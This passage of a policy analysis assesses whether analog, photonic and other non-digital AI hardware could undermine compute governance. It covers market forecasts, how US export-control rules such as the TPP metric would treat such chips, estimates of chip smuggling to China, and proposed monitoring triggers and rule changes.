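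- **A repeat order from a large cloud company (ratio 5, giving 21%).** A first order may be a trial, but a second means that the hardware was useful. The buyer's motives matter too. The Standard's *Lightelligence jumps 380 per cent on HKEX debut* names Alibaba, China Mobile, Lenovo and ZTE as investors that are also existing or potential customers. An order from one of them would prove less than one from a company without shares.
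- **An analog or photonic unit in a mainstream AI chip (ratio 10, giving 34%).** If NVIDIA, AMD or Google announced volume production of such a chip, most of the later steps in the chain would become much easier.
- **No independent test of a complete system by the end of 2028 (ratio one-third, giving 1.7%).** By then a challenger would have to move from its first convincing result to a tenth of the market in seven years, during which digital chips would keep improving.

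Sales are another measure, and companies publish them more often than energy tests. Frost & Sullivan puts optical computing sales in China at RMB 119 million in 2026. Those sales would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year until 2035 to reach a tenth of the worldwide AI computing market that the firm expects for 2031. It expects them to roughly double each year until 2029 and then grow by about 70% in 2030. Revenue is an imperfect measure of computing done, but growth slower than 2.7-fold would mean photonic chips were falling behind unless they were also far cheaper per operation.

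Lightelligence's filings provide a similar check. HKEXnews' *概要*, the summary of its listing document, classifies it as a pre-commercial company because it did not meet the exchange's revenue requirement. If interconnect sales end that status, the forecast should not change. Frost & Sullivan, in HKEXnews' *Industry Overview*, from another company's draft listing document, expects sales of optical links for data centres to rise from $16.2 billion in 2025 to $88.7 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is roughly 400 times the firm's forecast for optical computing in China that year, so a photonic company can grow very quickly through interconnect without bringing a hardware shift closer.

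## Would the new hardware escape controls built around advanced fabs?

To control AI hardware, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. New hardware would escape the controls on machines if a country could make it without those machines, and the controls on chips if the rules did not cover it. The same chip can escape one control but not the other. When a Chinese fab makes a processor for a Chinese buyer, in practice only the controls on machines have much force. The controls on chips matter when the maker or seller is a company such as TSMC or NVIDIA.

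The controls on machines target particular manufacturing generations. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's summary, covers the machines that the United States added to its list in October 2023. With limited exceptions, fabs use them only for logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, or for chips with non-planar transistors, in which the channel rises above the silicon surface and the gate surrounds it on several sides. Most chipmakers adopted these transistors at about that generation, so the two criteria cover nearly the same production lines. Lines that make 22-, 28- or 90-nanometre chips mostly fall outside this part of the controls.

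### Which families need an advanced fab?

Analog in-memory computing doesn't strictly need an advanced fab, although several of its best chips have come from one. TetraMem's first chip uses a 22-nanometre process and its next will use a 12-nanometre one, and IBM ran the language model ALBERT on a 14-nanometre chip. Anatrix says mature production lines can make its matrix solver.

An analog chip also loses less efficiency than a digital one when it is made on an older line. The minimum energy of a data converter, 12 × kT × 4ᵇ, depends on temperature and precision but not on transistor size. Real converters use more than this minimum, and both they and the digital circuits around the arrays improve with newer processes, so an analog chip still loses some efficiency on an older line.

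Storage is a bigger problem for anyone limited to older production lines. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 15,600 of TetraMem's 12-nanometre chips, and more at 22 nanometres. The alternative is to keep the weights in separate memory, which loses much of the benefit of in-memory computing.

Photonic chips are the strongest candidates for production without advanced fabs. They use light with a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometres, guided through channels hundreds of nanometres wide, so makers don't need the finest patterns. *Controlling Light*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Lightmatter made its optical parts on a 90-nanometre process. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, reportedly used a decades-old 180-nanometre process to make ACCEL, a photonic chip from Tsinghua University. ACCEL's developers claimed that it was 3,000 times as fast as a leading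 GPU on certain vision tasks and 4 million times as energy efficient. CSIS considers the chip's abilities narrow and its route to market unclear.

The electronics beside the optics are harder to make on old production lines. CSIS reports that Lightmatter used 12-nanometre electronics, which are well behind the 7-nanometre process of NVIDIA's A100 but still inside the restricted range. Lightelligence's founder argued in 2020 that photonics would let 28-nanometre electronics do the work of 7-nanometre chips. Whether it would depends on how much of the computation the optics take over. In the earlier illustration, a multiplier that used a tenth of the energy cut a chip's total from 100 units to 37, of which 30 went to everything else. An older process that doubled the energy used by everything else would raise the total to 67, and one that tripled it would raise the total to 97, removing almost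 all of the saving.

Superconducting logic depends more on unusual materials than on fine lithography. Chips from the C3 period had fewer than 100,000 junctions, so lithography did not limit them. However, a company trying to catch up with CMOS would have to pack in far more junctions, and would eventually need better lithography too.

Most neuromorphic hardware is digital and needs the same fabs as other processors. Intel made Loihi 2 with an early version of its first EUV process. Analog designs can be made without EUV. Carver Mead's group built theirs in the 1980s, when production lines printed features more than 1,000 nanometres wide.

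| Family | Process used or claimed | Parts that may still need advanced suppliers | Special inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | 22, 14 and 12 nm; Anatrix claims mature lines | Memory for models too big for the arrays | Resistive, phase-change or flash cells |
| Photonic | 180 nm for ACCEL; 90 nm optics with 12 nm electronics for Lightmatter | Electronics, high-bandwidth memory | Lasers |
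| Superconducting | Coarser than advanced CMOS so far | Memory | Niobium compounds, helium refrigeration |
| Neuromorphic, analog designs | Older lines are enough | Digital interfaces | None in particular |

### Where new chokepoints could arise

A chip that doesn't need EUV can still depend on a few suppliers for something else, and for photonic processors this is often memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, requires a licence to send high-bandwidth memory to China. The control applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). A photonic processor that loads its weights from such memory would still be subject to the control even if every other part came from an old Chinese line. An in-memory chip would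 avoid the control only for models that fit in its arrays.

The memory rule doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory packaged with a logic chip if the package mainly does processing. The rules treat such a package as a processor, and whether it is controlled depends on its computing performance. If the rules didn't count the performance of an analog or photonic processor, the memory packaged with it could escape control too.

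Lasers are a chokepoint that China could use against others. Many are made from indium phosphide, and China controls most of the supply and has required licences to export it since February 2025. Stanciuc reports that the chief executive of IQE, which makes semiconductor wafers, called access to indium phosphide wafers a key risk for the industry. The Netherlands is spending €153 million on a pilot line in Eindhoven that should start working with 6-inch indium phosphide wafers in 2027, but the line will turn wafers into devices, so it will also need a supply of them.

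Switching laser materials may only replace one dependence with another. Gallium arsenide lasers, which Volantis has chosen, avoid indium phosphide, but China also produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium and has restricted its export since 2023. Other designs need neither material. Microsoft's optical computer used tiny LEDs instead of lasers, and Stanciuc mentions a Swiss start-up that builds photonic chips on thin-film lithium niobate. A laser shortage would affect builders of ordinary GPU clusters first, because optical interconnect uses far more lasers today than photonic computing does.

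A large superconducting installation would probably cool its chips with helium plants like those at particle accelerators, which only a few companies build. Quantum computers need extreme cold too, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) put new controls on several quantum items, including some cryogenic coolers. A government that wanted to restrict superconducting computing would therefore have a precedent, and the equipment it would need to control is bulky and hard to hide.

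### How the 2022 rules counted analog chips

US rules identify AI chips through an entry on the export control list numbered 3A090. The first version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. A chip of this kind needed a licence if its score reached 4,800. For digital units the score was

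bit length × TOPS

A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

The 2022 text explicitly covered most of the challengers that compute with analog signals. It had a separate paragraph for analog, multi-value and multi-level units, which replaced the bit length with a fixed 8, so an analog chip also reached the threshold at 600 TOPS. If a chip mixed analog and digital units, the exporter had to add their scores. The notes listed processing units that use photonics, memristors (cells that store a weight as resistance), spintronics and analog memory, along with "spiking units".

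The notes also explained how to count operations in an unfamiliar device. A unit performs 2N − 1 operations each time it updates an output from N inputs, and every adjustable weight counts as an input. An array column with 256 inputs and 256 weights therefore has N = 512 and performs 1,023 operations per output. An engineer would count 511, from 256 multiplications and 255 additions. Read literally, the definition doubled an analog array's score. But the bureau also assumed that a device's TOPS was the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure, and makers normally use the engineer's count.

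### What TPP replaced

In October 2023 the bureau rewrote the entry. The new version dropped the condition on data exchange between chips and replaced bits × TOPS with total processing performance, or TPP, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It also replaced the four scoring paragraphs of 2022, including the one for analog units, with paragraphs that begin with chips "having one or more digital processing units". *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, describes the change as a simplification that also expanded the control, so the bureau probably did not mean to exempt analog chips.

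The formula, which the February 2025 text repeats, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The exporter sums the result over all processing units on the chip. An H200 GPU does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without skipping zeros, so its TPP is about 15,800.

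The rewrite also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Wiley explains that it is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. The current paragraphs are:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| a | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more |
| b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
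| c | High-bandwidth memory |

Paragraphs a and b leave out chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres.

The definition of density counts only the area of logic chips with non-planar transistors. A processor made entirely on a 28- or 90-nanometre line has no such area, so its density is undefined and the parts of the rule that depend on density appear not to apply. It would need a licence only if its TPP reached 4,800, about 30% of the H200's. This hardly matters for digital chips, because reaching even that level on an old line would take a great deal of silicon and power. But an analog or photonic chip that depended less on dense transistors could come close to the limit, and a buyer could then combine several of them, the workaround the density rule was written to prevent.

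### Is an analog array a digital processing unit?

A note in the current rule lists in-memory processors among the chips that 3A090 includes, along with GPUs and neural processors. But the list also covers digital in-memory chips, and it doesn't settle whether the rule counts analog arithmetic.

A chip falls under paragraph a or b only if it has one or more digital processing units, and nearly every analog or photonic design has some. The exporter then adds up TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", a phrase that doesn't specify digital units. Suppose a chip has analog arrays rated at 700 TOPS and digital cores rated at 50, both at 8 bits. If all the units count, its TPP is 6,000 and it needs a licence, but if only the digital ones count, its TPP is 400 and it doesn't. Both readings are defensible, though counting all the units fits the rule's purpose better. Companies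 can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion.

A case involving central processing units (CPUs) suggests that the wording of the thresholds will matter more than the list of chip types. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that some CPUs had crossed the thresholds because designers had added units for matrix multiplication. The bureau had left CPUs off the list and probably never meant to control them, but CSET concluded that the rule covers them anyway. By the same logic, an in-memory processor could be on the list and still escape the controls if its arithmetic didn't count towards TPP.

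### Chips without a fixed bit length

Even if analog units count, their TPP is hard to calculate. The rule uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. In most analog chips those numbers start out digital, so they have a bit length. The in-memory chip that Yang and colleagues built reaches 1,023 TOPS per watt with 2-bit weights but only 8.4 with 7-bit inputs. Multiplying by bit length gives 2,046 and 59, so at the same power the 2-bit setting would score about 35 times as high. The rule requires the exporter to use the highest score, so the chip might need a licence because of a setting that is too imprecise for most AI models. The 2022 method, with its fixed multiplier of 8, would have exaggerated the difference further.

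Some of the newer designs fit the formula even less well. The signal in Microsoft's optical computer stays analog through about nine rounds, so the numbers being multiplied have no bit length inside the loop. An oscillator chip of the kind Unconventional AI is developing may do no separate multiply-and-add steps at all, because its answer is the state the circuit settles into. A regulator could work out how many operations a digital chip would need to get the same result, but the rule contains no method for doing so.

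Makers also have some control over a chip's TPP, because the bureau assumes the highest figure they advertise. When a company publishes no rating, someone has to calculate it. CSET notes that this already requires subjective choices for CPUs, such as whether to use the normal or the boosted clock speed, and it asked the bureau for guidance. For a photonic processor, the equivalent choice would be whether to count each pass of light or each usable result. The two counts differ by a factor of four for the Heidelberg processor, which needed four passes to reach its reported accuracy.

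TPP applies unchanged to superconducting logic because the logic is digital. However, its chips contain no non-planar transistors, so only the TPP threshold of 4,800 would apply.

Measures of computing power have become outdated before. In 1988 NIST reviewed a draft handbook for interpreting the export measure then in use, the Processing Data Rate, whose definitions had been changing for 15 to 20 years. Today's definition of a supercomputer is also tied to particular kinds of arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the threshold at 100 petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) of 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. Lightmatter's processor uses a 16-bit format, so its optical parts could not meet either threshold, however many processors were installed.

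### Checks at the factory

One rule avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how a chip calculates. Since January 2025, contract fabs and packaging companies have had to presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if a designer accepted by the bureau, which Chinese designers can't be, vouches for the chip's performance, or if they show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. From 2027 the limit rises to 35 billion for packages without high-bandwidth memory.

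If a Chinese company ordered a processor like Lightmatter's, with 50 billion transistors in one package, TSMC would have to treat it as controlled even if it used light to multiply. A small analog chip would fall below the transistor limit. The limit is higher for packages without high-bandwidth memory, which also favours in-memory designs because one of their aims is to avoid that memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) kept this presumption of control in place in April 2026 and gave designers until the end of the year to apply for approval. The presumption does not apply to 28-nanometre chips or chips made in Chinese fabs.

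### Licences for China

Exporters need a licence to send chips in paragraph a or b to China, though some, including data-centre chips in paragraph b, may qualify for a faster exception procedure. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) records that under the first version of the rule, the bureau would presumptively refuse licence applications. In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter meets conditions such as independent testing in the United States. More powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal.

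The H200 falls within the range for case-by-case review. A buyer could therefore gain less from a gap in the definitions, because an unlicensed analog chip would have to compete with GPUs that the United States may allow into China anyway. None of the analog or photonic processors on sale comes close to the H200. Lightmatter's processor, at 65.5 TOPS in a 16-bit format, would have a TPP of about 1,050 even if the rule counted all of its arithmetic. EnCharge's EN100, at just over 200 TOPS, would have a TPP of about 1,600 at 8 bits or 800 at 4 bits, but the rule does not cover it either way because it is a chip for laptops and workstations.

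### Laws that count training operations

Some AI laws use a model's training computation as a sign of how risky it may be. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that such thresholds don't work for neuromorphic hardware. Its activity is better measured in pulses than in floating-point operations, so a capable system could stay far below a threshold. Some of these chips also keep adjusting their weights while in use, so there is no clear point at which to stop counting training operations. Analog training would raise a similar problem, because it computes with electrical currents or light instead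 of floating-point operations.

The problem is real but not urgent, because nearly all large models learn their weights on digital chips. A network trained on GPUs and later moved to an analog chip would have an ordinary count of training operations. Kashif and colleagues' main hardware example, IBM's NorthPole, is also weaker than it looks, because it is digital and runs models that developers trained elsewhere. Its 4-bit integer operations are not literally floating-point operations, but anyone can count them.

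### China's photonic programme

Chinese officials and companies have noticed that photonic chips need less advanced equipment. In March 2023 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said photonics could help China "change lanes and overtake", in CSIS's translation. She pointed to a photonic production line planned by the Beijing company Sintone, whose president said the line would not need EUV machines. CSIS could not find out what became of it. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for national laboratories in several fields, including photonics. CSIS found other signs of interest from the leadership but called them highly circumstantial.

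A photonic computing laboratory opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in June 2026. It will work on chip architectures, optical components, algorithms, commercial applications, and the integration of optics with silicon, according to Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important route to more computing power but said fundamental scientific problems kept the chips from reaching their theoretical performance. Stan (2026), in *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, reports that Lightelligence is a partner and interprets the laboratory as a sign that Beijing wants a way around US controls. "Shanghai Key Laboratory" is a municipal designation, so the laboratory is better evidence of the city's ambitions than of a national plan.

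In 2023, CSIS doubted that photonic chips would replace electronic ones soon. It noted that they handle a narrow range of calculations, would need new software, and may be years or decades from wide use. Photonic processors have sold little since then, which is consistent with its caution. American and allied companies are investing in the same technology, so China has no assured lead. But CSIS also warned the United States that losing access to the best machines need not limit China's chipmaking permanently, and that the controls could push China to invest more in alternatives.

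Prinano, a company in Hangzhou, makes nanoimprint equipment, which presses a circuit pattern into a coating with a mould instead of projecting it with light. In June 2026 the company said that it had validated mass production of photonic chips on 8-inch wafers without deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, at about a tenth of the usual cost. Liu (2026), *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, took this claim from a post on Prinano's own WeChat account.

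Prinano's chips are the kind used in optical communication, sensing and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They are not AI processors. Photonic parts rarely need the advanced DUV machines that China can't buy, so the main benefit of nanoimprint for now would be lower cost. Liu reports disagreement about whether nanoimprint can deliver the volumes and yields that manufacturers need, and about its value for chips that aren't photonic. A photonic AI processor would need non-photonic chips too, because its data converters and control circuits are electronic.

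## How should compute governance prepare for an unlikely hardware shift?

Compute governance means steering AI by restricting or tracking the computing power it needs. A hardware shift would undermine it only if three things happened. The shift would have to come, a country under export controls would have to be able to make the new hardware without the machines it can't buy, and regulators would have to fail to adapt their rules in time. Multiplying rough chances for the three gives the risk by 2035:

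10% × 30% × 50% = 1.5%

The 10% is the top of the forecast range for a shift, and the other two numbers are judgements. One way to reach 30% is to weight each hardware family by its share of the forecast. Analog chips from CMOS fabs account for about two-thirds of the forecast and photonic processors for most of the rest. If a quarter of the successful analog designs and two-fifths of the photonic ones did not need restricted machines, the weighted average would be 30%.

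### How firm is the 1.5%?

| Factor | Value used | Plausible range | Product if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware shift by 2035 | 10% | 3–10% | 0.45–1.5% |
| A version that needs no restricted machines | 30% | 10–60% | 0.5–3% |
| Rules that fail to adapt in time | 50% | 20–80% | 0.6–2.4% |

With every factor at its lowest value the product is 0.06%, and with every factor at its highest it is 4.8%.

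The least certain factor is whether a competitive analog or photonic system would need restricted machines, because nobody has built such a system yet. A design that works with old electronics in a laboratory may lose its advantage in a data centre. A shift could also leave the chokepoint intact, for example if NVIDIA bought an analog design and TSMC made it on its newest process.

A recent change to US export controls gives some evidence of how fast rules adapt. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia then bought the chips and sold computing time to Chinese companies. BIS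 did not explicitly address the gap until November 2026, three years later. It put the text on display on 16 November and brought it into force on 19 November, before the public had commented. Deciding to act took far longer than putting the rule into force, and preparation can shorten the time needed to decide.

The last two factors also depend on each other. If a Chinese fab can make the hardware for Chinese buyers on machines it already owns, US rules on chip sales would have little effect, and regulators would have to restrict some other input. Raising the chance of failure to 80% for that reason would increase the product to 2.4%.

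A worldwide forecast can also miss a shift inside China. By the estimates below, China has roughly 9% of the world's AI computing, so a new technology could supply half of China's new computing and still fall short of the 10% threshold worldwide. Chinese buyers might accept weaker hardware because they can't freely buy the best GPUs. But Frost & Sullivan's forecasts imply that optical computing will have only about 1.4% of China's AI computing market in 2035, which suggests that a shift in China is unlikely too.

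### How large are the present leaks?

Smuggling already supplies a large part of China's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing and a third of China's.

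Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling to China in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI estimates at 10% to 80%.

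Other estimates differ. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted NVIDIA hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts to as many as 1.5 million GPUs. NVIDIA calls smuggling insignificant and cites recent court cases that involve less than 0.5% of products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But those cases cover only what investigators have found, and a small share of NVIDIA's worldwide sales can be a large share of China's supply. Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

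Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing. The November rule may reduce the rented share, but it is too new to have a measurable effect.

The US also relaxed its controls in January 2026, letting NVIDIA sell H200 GPUs to China under licence, up to half the quantity it shipped to US customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100, so that stock alone nearly equals Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling. Grunewald estimates only about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to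 China despite US approval* reports that NVIDIA said on 17 November it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. For now, Beijing's import restrictions and NVIDIA's decision are holding these chips back more than US rules are.

China also makes its own AI chips. Its fabs can't buy EUV machines, but they can print fine patterns with DUV machines by splitting each pattern into several exposures. This method, called multiple patterning, adds steps and produces more faulty chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is aiming to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 is equivalent to half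 an H100, so that would be about 375,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI also puts Huawei's output this year below 4% of NVIDIA's and identifies high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main bottleneck.

Better algorithms are harder to measure but could matter more than any of these. Sastry and colleagues explain that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year. If it halved annually, an illustrative rate, a developer with one five-hundredth of the necessary chips today would have enough in nine years. By comparison, a multiplier ten times as efficient might make a complete system only two or three times as efficient.

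If a third of China's AI computing is smuggled, smuggling has increased the total by half. A 1.5% chance of a hardware shift would have the same expected effect only if the new hardware added about 33 times as much computing as China would otherwise have. Most attention should therefore go to smuggling and rental, which are already happening. The hardware risk justifies measures that are cheap or that also help with those two problems.

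### Were chips ever a permanent chokepoint?

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues expected compute governance to survive a change of hardware. They judged that neuromorphic chips would probably still need the silicon supply chain in the short term, that optical computing was mostly speculative, and that new hardware would not remove the need for computing power. It is true that AI developers would still need computing power, but if many countries could make the new hardware, governments could no longer control that power through a few suppliers.

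Their argument about falling costs is stronger. Better algorithms and chips give more people access to existing AI capabilities, but the companies with the most computing power can use the same improvements to build more capable models. The most capable models would still come from a few developers, whom governments can regulate. This holds as long as more computing keeps producing better models.

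Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) rejects the idea of a permanent chokepoint. It points to smuggling, to algorithms that reduce the need for chips, and to the growing importance of spreading AI through the economy, for which smaller models are often enough. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its US rivals. DeepSeek shows that a developer can adapt to a shortage, but we can't tell from this example how much better its models would have been with more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

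CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues the opposite. It cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail NVIDIA's by three to four years until at least 2030.

The disagreement depends partly on what the controls are for. They can preserve a lead in computing power, and the gap between Huawei and NVIDIA suggests that they still do, but they can't permanently keep a rival from a given level of ability, because algorithms will eventually bring it within reach. Chatham House is right that policy shouldn't rest on chips alone. But some of the layers it proposes, such as limits on training computation and identity checks for cloud customers, also depend on knowing who has how much computing power, so a hardware shift could weaken them too.

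### Measuring what a chip delivers

Regulators could rate chips by the work they do, whatever physics they use. A laboratory would run a set of reference tasks on the chip and work out how fast a digital chip would have to be to match it. In the terms of the existing measure, total processing performance (TPP), the score would be

equivalent TPP = 2 × (M / t) × b

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a digital chip needs for the task. The new chip's time on the task, in seconds, is t, and b is the bit length at which a digital chip reaches the same accuracy. An oscillator chip that took one second to do a task requiring 500 trillion digital steps, and matched 8-bit accuracy, would score 8,000, well above the licensing threshold of 4,800. The laboratory wouldn't need to identify separate multiplications inside the chip.

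The testing has a precedent in the January 2026 policy, which requires independent tests in the United States before H200s go to China. Testing needs laboratories, staff and a set of tasks that is updated regularly. The main weakness is that a maker could limit a chip's speed in software and remove the limit after the test. The tests would also miss chips made and used inside China.

Rewording the existing rule would take much less effort. BIS could state that TPP counts every processing unit on a chip, including analog and optical ones, as its 2022 rule did in effect. The ambiguity now affects remote access to chips as well as their sale. The November rule requires a licence when chips go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*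 (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Processors whose analog arithmetic didn't count could fall outside the controlled category, and a data centre could then rent out any number of them.

### Monitoring with agreed triggers

Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. They point to the US programme for dangerous pathogens, whose list the law requires officials to review at least every two years. A review works better if officials decide beforehand what each finding would lead to, since the rental gap stayed open for three years after it appeared. The triggers could be these:

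| Observation | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| An analog or photonic server beats a digital one on energy in an independent test | Begin testing delivered performance and publish draft rules |
| A large cloud company places a repeat order | Apply the new measure to exports |
| A Chinese fab makes such processors in volume on unrestricted machines | Decide which remaining inputs to control |
| No independent test of a complete system by the end of 2028 | Return to a brief annual review |

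Past winners took about five years or more to go from first sale to dominance. A government that needs three years to act would probably have some time to spare if it started when a challenger first won an independent test, but might not if it waited until sales were large.

Monitoring would take a few specialists and a budget for buying and testing chips. It may miss hidden Chinese orders and production, and a trigger can't force a reluctant government to act. Requiring each review to be published would at least make inaction visible. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest an international body that would decide which chips matter for AI and keep a register of fabs, chips and data centres. The register would have to include older fabs to catch an analog or photonic processor.

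### Memory, packaging and data centres

Controls on high-bandwidth memory already hold back Huawei and would also restrict photonic processors that run large models. The November rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that certain customers' advanced chips fall outside the controls. Neither measure would restrict an in-memory chip that held a whole model and was made in an older factory.

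Data centres are visible whatever chips they contain. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor AI hardware or enforce rules on it, and judges cloud billing records and coarse monitoring of electricity use ready to use now. Other methods are more closely tied to GPUs. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals that include activity in the accelerators' cores and memory, but photonic hardware might produce different signals.

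Electricity use would also become a weaker sign of AI training. Ansari notes that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Hardware three times as efficient would need about 50 kilowatts for the same work, which is easier to hide. Power readings alone also don't show whether a facility is running AI or a climate simulation.

Some proposals would build meters into the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Work started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, close to the end of the forecast period. A meter designed to count a GPU's floating-point operations would not work on an analog chip without changes, so designers should plan from the start for other ways of measuring work.

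Checking who uses a data centre depends less on the hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must now obtain records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese or other restricted companies own or control the customers. Exporters and cloud companies bear the cost, and customers lose some privacy. The checks fail if customers hide their ownership or if data centres use no controlled technology.

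### Controlling new inputs early

A government could also restrict special inputs, such as lasers, modulators or the machines that deposit unusual memory materials, before the new hardware succeeds. These controls have the most effect while few companies make an input and no rival has built its own supply. But acting early requires guessing which design will win, and a wrong guess costs suppliers sales without protecting anything.

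For photonics, a broad restriction would mostly affect optical links for ordinary data centres, which use many of the same parts as photonic AI hardware. The United States also has limited leverage, because raw gallium comes almost entirely from China, which requires licences for its exports of indium phosphide. It makes more sense to record now who makes each input and decide on controls only after one of the triggers has occurred.

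### Rules that don't rely on hardware

Rules can instead apply to AI models and the companies that build them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which laws that use the size of a training run to judge a model's abilities may miss improvements that come from letting models compute for longer while answering. Caputo recommends more transparency from developers and closer attention to data, algorithms and the computing used to run models. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities.

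Tests of a model's abilities remain valid whatever hardware trained it. They require skilled evaluators and access to the models, and they can miss abilities that nobody thought to test. They apply mainly to developers within a government's reach, so they cannot replace export controls for slowing a foreign rival. But tests can cover dangerous specialised models that need little computing, which compute governance can't reliably reach, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

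### Would early controls do more harm than good?

Early controls could hurt domestic start-ups trying to make the new hardware. They have few customers, and a licence requirement could lose them foreign orders they need to survive. This is a good argument against restricting inputs now, but a weak one against clarifying how the rules count analog and optical arithmetic. Neither Lightmatter's processor nor EnCharge's EN100 would need a new licence, even if the rules counted all of its arithmetic. The clarification would burden start-ups only later, once their chips were powerful enough to need a licence.

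A new restriction on a particular laser or material could also alert rivals to promising technology. But counting photonic arithmetic would reveal very little, because the 2022 US rule already named photonics and memristors, and Chinese officials have publicly promoted photonic chips since at least 2023.

A third objection is that current controls on digital CMOS push money towards its alternatives. This is plausible, because companies that can't buy an input have more reason to invest in doing without it, a response economists call induced innovation. Sastry and colleagues argue that denying chips to China strengthens the incentive to build a separate supply chain, and Chatham House cites DeepSeek and Huawei as examples of adaptation. Neither source measures how much of the effort the controls caused, and their examples involve digital chips and better algorithms, not new kinds of hardware.

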